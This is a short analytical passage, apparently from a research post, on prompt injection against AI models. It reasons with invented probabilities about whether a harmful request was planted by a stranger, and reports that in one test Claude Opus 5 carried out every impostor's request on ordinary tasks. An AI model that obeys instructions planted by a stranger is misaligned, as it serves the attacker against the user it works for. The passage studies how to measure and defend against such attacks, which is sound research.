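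A harmful request is also evidence about who wrote it. Suppose an assistant starts with a 50% chance that its user wants a request carried out and a 50% chance that a stranger planted it. An extra algebra question is about as likely in either case, so the estimate stays at 50%. A request to send private files to an unknown address might be 50 times as common among planted requests as among wanted ones, and the chance that the user wants it would then fall to 1 in 51, or about 2%. The numbers are invented, but by this reasoning a model that cares only about what its user wants could refuse the harmful request and carry out the harmless one.

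The Gray Swan attacks in Anthropic's comparison aimed at irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, destroying files or moving money, so a model could score close to zero on them and still carry out every harmless request that a stranger planted. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in that comparison, yet in Edelman and colleagues' test of mostly ordinary tasks, it did what the impostor asked every time. The attackers in that test also had more freedom over formatting, so the difference in harm may not explain the whole gap. To measure how much harm matters, researchers could plant harmless and harmful requests in the same place with the same disguise, and also measure how often the model carries out each request when its own user makes it.
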